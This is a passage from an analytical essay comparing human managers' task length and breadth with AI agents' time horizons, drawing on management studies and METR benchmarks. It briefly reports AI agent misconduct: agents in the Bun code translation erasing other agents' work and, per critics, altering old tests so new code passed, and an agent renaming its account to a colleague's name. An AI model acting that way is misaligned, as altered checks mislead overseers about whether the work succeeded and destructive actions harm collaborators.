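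They do suggest another way that long tasks can make a role look broad. The purchasing manager's contract, discussed earlier, took three months but only forty hours of work, or about 8 percent of a quarter's working time. While waiting for one supplier to reply, the manager can work on a dozen other contracts, and so may be dealing with thirteen suppliers at any one time. If suppliers replied immediately, the manager could finish a contract a week, dealing with only one supplier at a time but still with thirteen over the quarter. A researcher who counted current contacts would conclude that longer tasks had made the job much broader, but counting contacts over the whole quarter would show no difference.

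### General managers and their networks

Mintzberg's counts show how much managers deal with other people but show less about what those dealings achieve over time. For *The General Managers* (1982), Kotter observed fifteen general managers in nine companies. In his account, the managers set an agenda, built a network of people, and then got the network to carry out the agenda.

This kind of evidence could show that a long task needs breadth, because it connects the people a manager depends on to the work. A manager whose agenda depends on colleagues, suppliers or customers who can refuse to cooperate will fail without a network. But all fifteen managers already had broad jobs, and Kotter did not compare them with people who had equally long agendas and narrow jobs. They may therefore have needed the network because the job was general management, not because the agenda was long.

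The managers' knowledge was also narrower than the title "general manager" suggests. Kotter argues that the best general managers are specialists who have spent most of their careers in one industry, since the detailed knowledge and large informal networks take years to acquire. So a manager can know a great many people while drawing on a fairly narrow range of experience. Managers also spend those years before the task begins, and can then use the network for something that takes a week.

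### Outsiders and strategy in chief executives' diaries

In *How CEOs Manage Time*, Porter and Nohria measured one kind of breadth directly, on a much larger scale. The study covered 27 chief executives of large companies with average revenue of $13.1 billion. For 13 weeks, each executive's assistant recorded the executive's time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for nearly 60,000 hours in total.

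The executives spent 30 percent of their working time with outsiders. They spent 16 percent with business partners, such as suppliers, bankers and consultants, 5 percent with the company's directors, and 9 percent on other commitments, such as industry groups, the media and government. They spent only 3 percent with customers, which dismayed most of the executives.

Porter and Nohria think time with customers naturally falls when someone moves from running one line of business to running the whole company. Tom Gentile, who led divisions at General Electric before becoming chief executive of the aircraft supplier Spirit AeroSystems, took part in the study and told *Harvard Business Review* that the top job brought new responsibilities to the board and investors, and many more to the media. Promotion therefore seems to bring contact with more kinds of outside parties but less contact with some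 of them. However, the head of a public company has to deal with directors and investors however long its projects take, so the variety could come entirely from the position.

The diaries are much less informative about horizon. The executives spent 21 percent of their time on strategy, 43 percent on their own agendas and 36 percent reacting to events, and these categories can overlap. None of them measures long-range work. Each agenda covered what the executive was pursuing in the quarter under study, and strategy included explaining the company's existing strategy to staff.

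The share of time spent on the agenda varied widely, from 14 to 80 percent. If the assistants had also noted when each item was due, Porter and Nohria could have tested whether executives with longer tasks spent more time with outsiders. Most research on time span has the opposite gap, because it records the length of tasks but not their breadth.

The diaries show that the executives spent 28 percent of their time alone, but only 18 percent of that time, about three hours a week, came in blocks of two hours or more. They did not withdraw for days to think, so they either did their long-range thinking in short stretches or did much of it in other people's company.

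### How soon departments learn their results

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch, of Harvard Business School, compared departments instead of ranks. In *Organization and Environment* (1967), they studied six plastics companies and then four companies that made packaged foods or containers. They asked managers how they divided their working time among matters that would affect profits within a month, within a quarter, within a year, or later. Production and sales managers worked mainly on matters that would affect profits soon, while research managers looked further ahead.

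Lawrence and Lorsch tied the difference to feedback, arguing that people's sense of time adjusts to how long they wait for definite results. A production manager may learn within hours that a batch of plastic is bad, and a sales manager within weeks that customers aren't buying. A research chemist can wait years to find out whether a new material works and whether anyone wants it.

This explanation is a serious rival to Jaques's because it doesn't mention breadth. A salesperson probably deals with more outside parties than a research chemist does, but has a much shorter horizon. Lawrence and Lorsch did not count outside contacts, so that comparison rests on what the jobs are generally like. They also found that coordination between departments worked better when the coordinators' time horizons lay between those of the departments they linked. The researchers had the longest horizons, even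 though the coordinators dealt with all the departments.

The two accounts overlap, since Jaques also measured the time before anyone could tell whether an employee had judged well. The invoice clerk's four weeks, for instance, were a delay in feedback. But Jaques thought this delay lengthened with the level of responsibility, whereas Lawrence and Lorsch thought it depended on the subject matter.

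Comparing two department heads who report to the same president would test whether time span tracks the scope of a job. Suppose the research head's longest task takes six years and the sales head's takes 18 months. Jaques would put the research head in Stratum V and the sales head in Stratum III, and would expect the research head to consider much higher pay fair. If both thought they deserved about the same pay, time span would be measuring how slowly research produces results. Atchison's study of navy scientists and engineers can't settle this, because everyone in it worked at research sites.

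Feedback delay explains why research looks further ahead than sales, but not why slow decisions should go to senior people. Crossman's measure of resources suggests a reason. A company might sensibly set limits by rank on the total resources someone can commit between checks.

Suppose department heads can use at most $5 million between checks. A plant manager who uses $50,000 a day needs a check within 100 days, while a research head who uses $2,000 a day can go 2,500 days, or almost seven years. Among people of the same rank, longer horizons would go with smaller daily resources. Higher ranks would have higher limits, so horizons and daily resources could both increase with rank. A single rule about risk could therefore produce the pattern that Jaques saw between ranks and the opposite pattern within each rank. The comparison of roles within one official grade, proposed earlier, would also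 test this.

### Jobs in which horizon and breadth come apart

Real jobs exist in all four combinations of short or long horizon and narrow or wide breadth, if breadth means people, resources and outside parties. The table omits kinds of knowledge because they are harder to classify.

| | Broad engagement | Narrow engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **Long horizon** | Chief executive of a large company, with plans of several years and 30 percent of working time spent with outsiders | Andrew Wiles, who spent seven years on one mathematical proof, mostly alone |
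| **Short horizon** | Commander of the response to a large wildfire, with over 1,000 people and plans for a day or less | Machine operator, with one lathe that takes a day to set up |

In the United States, the incident commander at a large wildfire typically works to plans that cover 12 or 24 hours, and a management team usually stays for about two weeks. The biggest fires can involve more than 1,000 people, along with aircraft, several government agencies, power companies and landowners. In Jaques's staffing norms, a workforce of that size belongs to a role with a time span of two to five years, but two weeks falls in the lowest stratum. The job resembles the corps commander's in combat, except that managing fires is the incident commander's normal purpose.

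Chief executives do similar work when a product fails or a cyberattack succeeds. In Porter and Nohria's study, 89 percent of them spent some time on crises, but crises took only 1 percent of their working time on average. Porter and Nohria argue that the chief executive can't delegate the response. A short task can therefore require the most senior person in the company because it affects so many people.

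A defender of Jaques could answer that jobs like these have longer time spans than they seem to. Jaques put an air traffic controller's at six months, and an emergency dispatcher's might be similar. But six months is still only in the second-lowest stratum, and it reflects how long a manager takes to notice small lapses, while the dispatcher's tasks are over in minutes.

Tasks with a long horizon and narrow scope matter more for the claim that long tasks need breadth. Wiles, then a professor at Princeton, began work on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1986 and kept the project almost entirely secret until shortly before he announced a proof in 1993. He repaired a gap found in checking in 1994, with his former student Richard Taylor. For most of that time he used few resources beyond his own working hours and didn't need to deal with anyone outside mathematics about the problem. No manager had assigned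 him the proof, so it has no time span in Jaques's sense, but its horizon was long. Company researchers do have managers and deadlines, which makes them better cases in principle, but Lawrence and Lorsch didn't record how narrow the researchers' jobs were.

Wiles could work narrowly because others worked broadly for him. Princeton paid his salary and raised the money for it, earlier mathematicians supplied theorems he relied on, and colleagues checked the result. But a mathematician with a one-week problem needs the same salary, library, theorems and referees. To show that longer tasks require more breadth, we would have to identify something that the longer task needs and the shorter one doesn't. In Wiles's case this was mainly the freedom to go years without a major result, which a tenured post gives to everyone who holds one, and the university didn't need a wider set of contacts to provide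 it in the seventh year than in the first.

The reply is more convincing for an experiment that runs for decades. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started growing twelve populations of bacteria to watch them evolve. Every day, somebody has to transfer a little of each to a fresh flask. That person has a short time span, like the technicians studying how a metal ages. Lenski used his own judgment to direct the work for more than three decades, but his job was broader. He had to keep winning grants and replacing the students and staff who left, and in 2022 the experiment moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas. A one-week experiment with the same bacteria would not have needed further grants or a successor.

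The two cases differ in whether the task outlasts the arrangements that support it. Wiles's post lasted longer than his proof took, while Lenski's experiment outlasted grants, staff and eventually his own time in charge. With five-year grants, a four-year project needs no renewal and a thirty-year project needs five. Length alone therefore adds dealings with the outside world. But these grow only in proportion to time, and most are with the same kind of outside party, so they wouldn't produce the steep growth in staff that Jaques's norms describe.

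A laboratory director may handle the renewals with funders so that a colleague can spend ten years on one question. The director's work makes the whole undertaking broader, but the colleague's own job is still long and narrow. Counting such support as part of a task would also mean counting the years that agencies spent training crews, hiring aircraft and making agreements with their neighbors before the wildfire commander arrived. The two-week fire would then be a long task as well as a broad one, and it would be hard to find any job that is short or narrow.

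## Measurements of length and breadth in AI tasks

Researchers who observed managers rarely recorded both how long a task lasted and how many people it involved. Both should be easier to record for AI agents, because software can log every action an agent takes. But the most widely used measurement, METR's time horizon, covers only length, measured by how long the task takes a human.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

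For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had skilled professionals attempt most of them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. The tasks take people from one second to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

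Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and software scores the results. Finally, the researchers fit a curve for each model:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time *t*. The researchers choose *h* and β to fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon. With a larger β, *p* falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

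Kwa and colleagues found that models reached 80 percent success only on tasks one-sixth to one-quarter as long as *h*. If the fraction is one-fifth, β is ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would fail 18 percent of ten-minute tasks and complete 12 percent of ten-hour tasks.

Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

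METR's definition of a task excludes one kind of breadth. A task can't be a collection of independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In Jaques's hierarchies, much of the breadth, measured in people, comes from dividing a long task among subordinates, but METR's definition leaves out the work that is easiest to divide this way.

### The latest figures and their limits

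From GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in 2025, AI time horizons rose from two seconds to about 110 minutes, doubling roughly every seven months. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 4 hours 49 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

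METR published its next update on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase every year.

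The individual figures are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the one for Opus 4.6 from 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals are wide partly because long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. When METR (2026) expanded its task collection in January, it had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

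METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon into 17 or 92 hours.

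Tenfold increases in the time tasks take people also don't always make them harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

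The time a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a program's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. In another experiment, the researchers gave the files and folders in a search task meaningless names and made the instructions vaguer. The time humans needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34 to 50 percent. The task took humans more than twice as long but involved no more people, resources or outside parties.

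A one-week time horizon is not the same as a one-week time span of discretion. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, and in METR's original tasks, software can score the result as soon as the agent stops, so nobody has to wait a week to find out whether the agent judged well. The goal also lies no further ahead than the end of the run.

### Whether longer tasks are messier

Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks of about a minute or longer for "messiness". They listed 16 features that they thought were common in real work and likely to trouble AI models. Five of these are somewhat relevant to breadth.

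| Feature | Kind of breadth | Why the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Changing environment | Outside events | The changes can all happen inside the workspace |
| Real-time coordination | People and outside parties | Running several processes of one's own at once also counts |
| Opponent that exploits mistakes | Outside parties | The opponent can be a program |
| Limited resource that the agent can't easily replace | Resources | A cap on the number of guesses counts |
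| Need to seek out information | Kinds of knowledge | Probing an unfamiliar program counts |

The other eleven make a task harder or less clear without making it broader. Four concern the situation: whether it is novel, whether the agent can reset it, whether an early mistake could do permanent damage, and whether the agent can tell which effects it caused. Four concern scoring: whether people do some of it, whether the criteria are partly hidden, whether the result has to serve an unstated purpose, and whether the agent has no ready way to check its answer. The last three are whether the task comes from real life, whether the agent has to modify its own tools or code, and whether it has to make itself generally more capable.

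Each feature adds one point to a task's messiness score. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Longer tasks tended to be messier, and very few short tasks had high scores. Kwa and colleagues compared success rates with those predicted from length alone and found that each extra point of messiness lowered success by roughly 8.1 percent. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained.

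Models improved just as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups.

The link between length and messiness resembles the pattern in Jaques's hierarchies but is weak evidence for it. Longer tasks could score higher on messiness simply because they have vaguer goals or no ready way to check the answer. Testing this would require comparing length with each of the five features in the table separately. Even then, the data couldn't show much about breadth in people, because none of the tasks required cooperating or competing with humans or other agents. The closest were five tasks that required code able to withstand an adversary.

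The yes-or-no ratings also make long tasks look broader. Suppose that each hour of work independently has a 5 percent chance of requiring some coordination. A one-hour task would then have a 5 percent chance of getting the point for coordination, an eight-hour task 34 percent, and a 40-hour task 87 percent. Longer tasks would look much broader even though coordination was equally likely in every hour of work. As with the resources a manager commits, a fair comparison would use a rate per hour or count the different parties involved.

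### Comparisons across domains

Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. In follow-up research, METR found that they were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

Differences in horizon between kinds of task don't show that horizons shrink as agents engage more with the world. METR attributes the gap in computer use partly to poor perception, and making coffee doesn't involve more people than proving a theorem. To isolate the effect of engagement, researchers would have to give the same agent two versions of a task, one with all the information in its files and one in which it has to get some of it from another person.

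Work inside companies seems to be harder for models than benchmark tasks. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 percent success, METR-style estimates of the time horizon were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. Naam derived those estimates from a more general index of model capabilities, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The rest could have several causes, since a single company task often requires background knowledge, cooperation with colleagues and a sense of what would be useful.

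Another of METR's new tests separates the last of these from the others. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful, although METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier. An agent can design an evaluation without consulting anyone outside its workspace, so the weak results probably reflect poor judgment, not a lack of outside contacts.

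### Long runs with few outside actions

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) measures a task's length in steps instead of hours. It sorts 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents into six categories: planning, memory, control of execution, training, evaluation, and foundations and safety. No category specifically covers dealing with people or organizations, although such work could fall under several of them. Researchers in the field seem to treat length mainly as a problem of keeping track of the task.

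*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little a long run may change outside the agent's workspace. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to the wrong person. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. The run lasted 22 minutes and included 98 actions, but the only changes outside the agent's workspace were the new account name and the misdirected message.

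If the agent had given up as soon as it began to wait, it would have taken about 17 actions and made the same two changes. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of a particular run, because repeated failures can stretch a twenty-step task to eighty steps. A study that compared the length of runs with the number of outside actions could therefore find a weak link just because unsuccessful agents repeat themselves.

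The number of outside actions doesn't measure their importance either. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would have erased the long wait but not the new account name. This was a single failed run in a simulation, so it shows only that length and outside action don't always go together.

Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using an AI model to annotate them. The original error concerned the agents' goals, plans, evidence or memory in 71 runs, coordination between agents in 11, and files or outside services in only two. But in most of the runs the agents were trying to answer research questions, so they had few opportunities to damage anything outside the system.

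Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending business, has much longer runs that can exceed 20 million tokens, although the individual decisions are simple. Every model that its developers tested had some runs that went wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop. The decisions can't be split up like METR's thousand math problems, because today's stock depends on last week's orders. The task resembles a broad job in that the agent has to order and sell goods and keep track of business relationships, but those relationships are all simulated.

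Mathematics is a better example of long work with little engagement, because the problem itself is real. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on unstructured problems. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the company's AI system found the proof on the third day of a run. Such a search needs computing power and earlier theorems, but no reply from a supplier or signature from a customer. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof-checking program Lean certified the result and human experts then went through it.

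The problem had been open for more than a decade, so a person might have needed a very long time to solve it, but nobody can measure that time because no person had found the proof. The run took three days, while Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. The case is good evidence that very hard work can stay narrow, but it can't show whether a run lasting several years would need new funding, equipment or permission.

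### Freelance projects and a ten-day run

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

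Length alone can't explain GPT-6 Astra's low score. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. If the model's time horizon is 40 hours and its success curve has the slope calculated earlier, it should complete about three-quarters of 11.5-hour tasks and more of the shorter ones. It should therefore score at least 37 percent from the shorter half of the projects alone.

But the difference doesn't measure the difficulty of dealing with clients, because the index leaves out work that requires interaction with a client or a team. The projects come from a real market, but the agent completes them in a closed workspace, where it gets a brief and some files and returns a finished product. Many of the projects involve design, video or three-dimensional models, which puts a model with weak perception at a disadvantage.

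The ten-day run in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* is more useful because its records cover both length and outside contact. The agent had to reproduce a published machine learning result. It woke up 211 times to review the work and decide what to do next, and it started 438 sessions in which other AI models carried out tasks. It used 2,215 of the 3,000 hours of processor time it was allowed on shared computers.

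One person attended to the project once a day. The records list 25 escalations to that person, about two and a half a day, and nine decisions that only that person could make. At the same rate, a hundred-day run would produce 250 escalations, but they could all go to the same person. The amount of contact would grow without becoming more varied, as with the grants for Lenski's experiment.

The number of escalations depends partly on the designers, who decided in advance which kinds of decision the agent had to pass on. Stricter rules would have produced more escalations on the same task. The number also comes from a single project whose outcome the designers could verify, not from a sample of the work that companies give to agents.

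A larger study would need the same records from many deployed agents. Wang and colleagues list most of what the logs should contain: actions, tokens, clock time, changes to outside systems, and the number of agents and sessions. Researchers would also need the target completion time and the number of different people and organizations involved. They could compare only successful runs on similar work, so that agents stuck in loops wouldn't distort the result.

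### How benchmark builders choose tasks

Benchmark designers have practical reasons to avoid tasks that involve the outside world. METR now runs each model six times on each task, and every run has to start from the same conditions. If one task were to negotiate a price with a real builder, the builder would remember the first attempt during the second. If the builder took a week to reply, six consecutive attempts would take at least six weeks. A simulated builder solves both problems but removes the engagement with the outside world that the test was supposed to measure.

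This selection could hide a real link between length and breadth. For example, if 10 percent of hour-long tasks in ordinary work required an outside party, compared with 80 percent of month-long tasks, a benchmark whose builders rejected every such task would show zero percent at both lengths. The remaining month-long tasks would also be unusual, with more proofs and large programs than a typical month of work contains. METR acknowledges a gap of this kind between its earlier tasks, which were all self-contained, and the months-long work that people do, most of which requires collaboration.

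Cost also limits the supply of long tasks. Kwa and colleagues timed their original collection using 2,529 hours of human attempts. Having three people complete a single month-long task, at 167 working hours each, would add about a fifth to that total. Builders can save money by estimating the time instead, but if they misjudge how long collaboration takes, their measurement of length will contain the same error.

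Other choices may overstate how much of an obstacle engagement is. Kwa and colleagues chose messiness features partly because they expected models to struggle with them, and acknowledge that this could exaggerate the features' effect on success. AI proofs also attract attention because mathematicians can verify them, while an agent could do equally good work over three days arranging a delivery without anyone publishing an account of it.

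Researchers could measure the bias by taking a random sample of work tasks. Before rejecting any, they would record each task's length and the people, resources, knowledge and outside parties it requires. They would then publish the share rejected at each length, and the reasons. If that share rose steeply with length because longer tasks needed outside parties, the rejected tasks would be better evidence of a link between length and breadth than any task left in the benchmark.

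## Whether the human pattern carries over to AI agents

Benchmark builders leave out most tasks that involve the outside world, so we can't tell from existing data whether longer AI tasks require more contact with it. Another approach is to ask whether the causes that could make long human roles broad also apply to AI agents. Of the four explanations, only the one about outside events gives an agent its own reason to deal with outsiders, and that reason depends more on how much calendar time passes than on the amount of work.

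### Ability and permission

Even if AI models had a single capacity for both length and breadth, as Jaques believed people do, their long tasks wouldn't need to be broad. Companies also get more for their money by giving a capable director a broad job, because the salary is the same as for a narrow one. That reason to combine length and breadth largely disappears for AI agents. Their cost depends mostly on how much the company uses them, so the company doesn't pay for unused capacity when it gives an agent a long, narrow task.

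*Can AI Do Strategy?*, an essay in *Strategy Science*, separates an AI system's strategic abilities from the discretion that organizations grant it. Time span measures only the discretion, so an agent able to carry out a five-year plan would have a time span of one day if a manager had to approve each day's work.

Doing tasks well and working well with others are also different abilities. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, build an economic model of firms around this distinction. In their worked example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers, human or AI, is

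1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1,

where *c* is the workers' average ability to coordinate. The best size is six workers when *c* is 0.75 and about 43 when *c* is 0.96. When *c* reaches 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. Skill at the tasks themselves doesn't appear in the formula, so agents that became much better at long tasks would produce more without needing larger teams. Imas and colleagues call the formula a little ad hoc and don't offer their scenarios as forecasts.

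### Agents that direct other agents

Nesting carries over more directly, because an agent can divide a long task among other agents just as a manager does among subordinates. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, used Anthropic's Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code into Rust. At one stage, 64 copies of Claude worked in four groups of 16. For each file, one copy wrote the new version, two others looked for faults in it, and another fixed them.

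The whole translation took 11 days and each file took far less, so the length of the work and the number of agents rose together, as containment predicts. But the agents worked on one body of code, and even without outsiders they had a coordination problem. Early on, some ran commands that set aside or erased other agents' unfinished changes, and Sumner had to forbid them. Sumner also watched the work for most of the 11 days and corrected the process when something went wrong.

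A system can also add agents without giving each one more knowledge. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system of seven agents that writes documents. One agent drafts the text and another checks it against the sources. A third judges the argument without access to the sources, so that they can't influence its opinion. Over 474 small projects, the checking agent classed 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Here, dividing the work was useful because it restricted what some agents knew.

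A long task may not need many agents. Imas and colleagues cite research in which adding agents produced about half the gain of letting a single agent reason longer. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributes less than 10 percent of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents.

### Managers' spans of control

A manager's span of control, the number of subordinates they supervise, is limited because each subordinate takes some of the manager's time. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models what happens when AI takes over the routine part of supervision. If each subordinate takes a fraction *c* of the manager's time, the manager can supervise at most 1/*c* people. An organization of *N* workers then needs log *N* / log(1/*c*) layers, rounded up. Some decisions still require a person, so *c* cannot fall below some minimum.

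Suppose each subordinate now takes a seventh of a manager's time, but only a fiftieth goes to decisions that a person must make. If AI handled the rest, a manager could supervise nearly fifty people instead of seven. An organization of 2,400 workers would then need two layers of managers instead of four, even if its longest projects took as long as before.

Farach assumes these floors and doesn't measure them, but cites two studies of real companies that point the same way. Ewens and Giroud found that, in a sample of more than 3,100 US public companies, firms cut management layers after adopting AI. Babina and colleagues found that firms investing in AI moved toward flatter structures, with proportionally fewer middle and senior employees. Neither finding is evidence that the remaining managers' tasks became longer.

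Other models differ on the direction of the change. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, also derive flatter hierarchies and wider spans, but assume that the cost of AI capability rises no faster than the cost of human skill. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), spans first narrow as AI improves and later widen. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model firms in which workers pass problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. Firms shrink when AI's knowledge matches that of the workers, and grow when it matches that of those colleagues. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that a firm might shrink to a single director with a swarm of agents.

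In these models, the number of people under a manager depends on costs, knowledge and how easily someone can check the work, not on how far ahead anyone plans. That is a reason not to use Jaques's staffing norms to predict how many agents a longer task will need. The models apply much less to outside parties, because they mainly concern how a firm organizes its own work.

### Outside events and faster work

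When an agent works quickly, the outside world has little time to change. If serious outside changes come once a year on average, as assumed earlier, a person who works on something for six months has a 39 percent chance of running into at least one, while an agent that finishes the same work in two days has a chance of about 0.5 percent.

Speed doesn't help when the result depends on events that the agent can't hurry. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that do digital work, distinguishes the length of a run from "work persistence", which is how long an agent stays responsible. Some work ends when the agent delivers it, while other work stays open for approvals or later events. In the survey's example, an agent responsible for keeping a service within its operating limits for a quarter may need only a short run each week. Its total run time might be a few hours,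 but outside events can upset its work at any point in those three months.

Their other term, "work openness", covers how much of the situation the agent has to discover. Reading the same fixed figures every week is a persistent task with little openness, while searching the web to answer a question is an open task that ends when the agent delivers the answer. Xu and colleagues found existing tests with every combination of persistence and openness. In OSWorld 2.0, for instance, new budget and vendor constraints arrive by team chat while the agent is filling in a purchase order, and the agent has to find and correct the affected entries. E-Commerce Bench covers a simulated year of business decisions.

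These examples show that the combinations exist, but not how common they are in ordinary work. They suggest that a long horizon exposes an agent to outside events only when something in the task can change in the meantime.

### Budgets set by the deployer

The budget explanation carries over least well, because agents don't have ranks that come with departments and multiyear budgets. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) compare companies with systems of agents in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. Management sets a company's goals, while the user or provider sets an agent's. A deployer can give an agent a month-long task without giving it access to a bank account, or give it that access for a task that takes ten minutes.

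Longer runs use more computing power. Techzine's *Bun switches from Zig to Rust with Claude’s help* puts the cost of the Bun translation at about $165,000 at standard rates, or $15,000 a day. A run twice as long at the same pace would cost twice as much without being broader in scope. The resources a manager commits between checks grow with time in the same way.

Deployers could still recreate the human pattern by convention. A company that thinks of some agents as senior staff might give them both long assignments and wide access. But professional advice would often separate the two. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on software requirements, advises against using agents when their actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or when nobody can verify the outcome. A company that followed this advice would give agents long tasks in closed settings and leave many broad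 tasks to people. Long AI tasks would then be narrower than long human ones because of company policy, regardless of what the tasks needed.

### Three assignments of six months' work

Suppose a company has three assignments, each of which would take a skilled person six months, or about 1,000 working hours. The assignments are to prove a theorem, move a well-tested program to a new programming language, and launch an electric kettle.

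The Bun translation gives a rough idea of the run time. Sumner thought a small team would need a year for it. If that means three people working 2,000 hours each, the agents did 6,000 hours of work in 264 hours, about 23 times as fast. At that pace, 1,000 hours of work would take 44 hours. A few days is also plausible for the proof, since the AI system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture did so on the third day of a run. For the kettle, the same pace applies only to the agent's own share, such as comparing factories and drafting contracts. In the table, samples and safety tests take two months, production and shipping take three, and sales take six. All the run times and dates are estimates.

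| | Proof | Software migration | Kettle launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Run time | 2 to 3 days | 2 days to a week | 2 to 3 days in total, spread over months |
| When someone can judge the result | Within a week, if a proof checker can verify it | Within two weeks for faults the tests catch; 1 to 3 months for those only users find | About 11 months after the start |
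| Outside parties | None | Users who report faults | Factory, test laboratory, shipper, retailers, buyers |
| Resources | Computing power | Computing power, the code and its tests | Computing power, plus money for stock and advertising |
| Permissions | Use of the workspace | Approval to release the new version | Authority to sign contracts, spend money and advertise |

Human working time can't explain the differences in engagement because it is the same for all three assignments, and run time barely differs. Only the date of judgment puts the assignments in the right order, from the proof to the kettle.

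Even the date of judgment is an imperfect guide to scope. Anthropic also used Claude to rewrite the live interface that customers use to reach its models. *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Because users of live systems often rely on quirks that no test covers, teams of agents then tracked down the differences between the new version and the old one. *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that this verification took months. It moved the date of judgment well beyond the run time, but comparing two versions of a program doesn't require a wider range of outside parties.

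The Bun translation also took longer to judge than to write. heise online's *AI Porting* reports that users soon found problems the old version didn't have. Critics objected that the translation changed some of the old tests so the new code would pass.

An agent's task can also have a wide scope but a short horizon. For example, an agent that auctions off a warehouse of unsold kettles in one afternoon may deal with hundreds of bidders, and the company knows the result by evening.

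A better guide might be how long the agent has to wait for other people to act. The wait would be long for the kettle, short for the proof and fairly short for Anthropic's interface. But this wait is nearly a measure of world engagement itself, so a link between the two would explain little.

The target completion time also depends on how the assignment is worded. It is five months if the goal is to get the kettle into shops, and eleven if the goal is to sell 20,000 kettles in the first six months. The agent needs the same factory, laboratory, shipper and retailers in both cases, but the longer assignment also depends on the buyers.

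### Why long tasks might still draw agents outward

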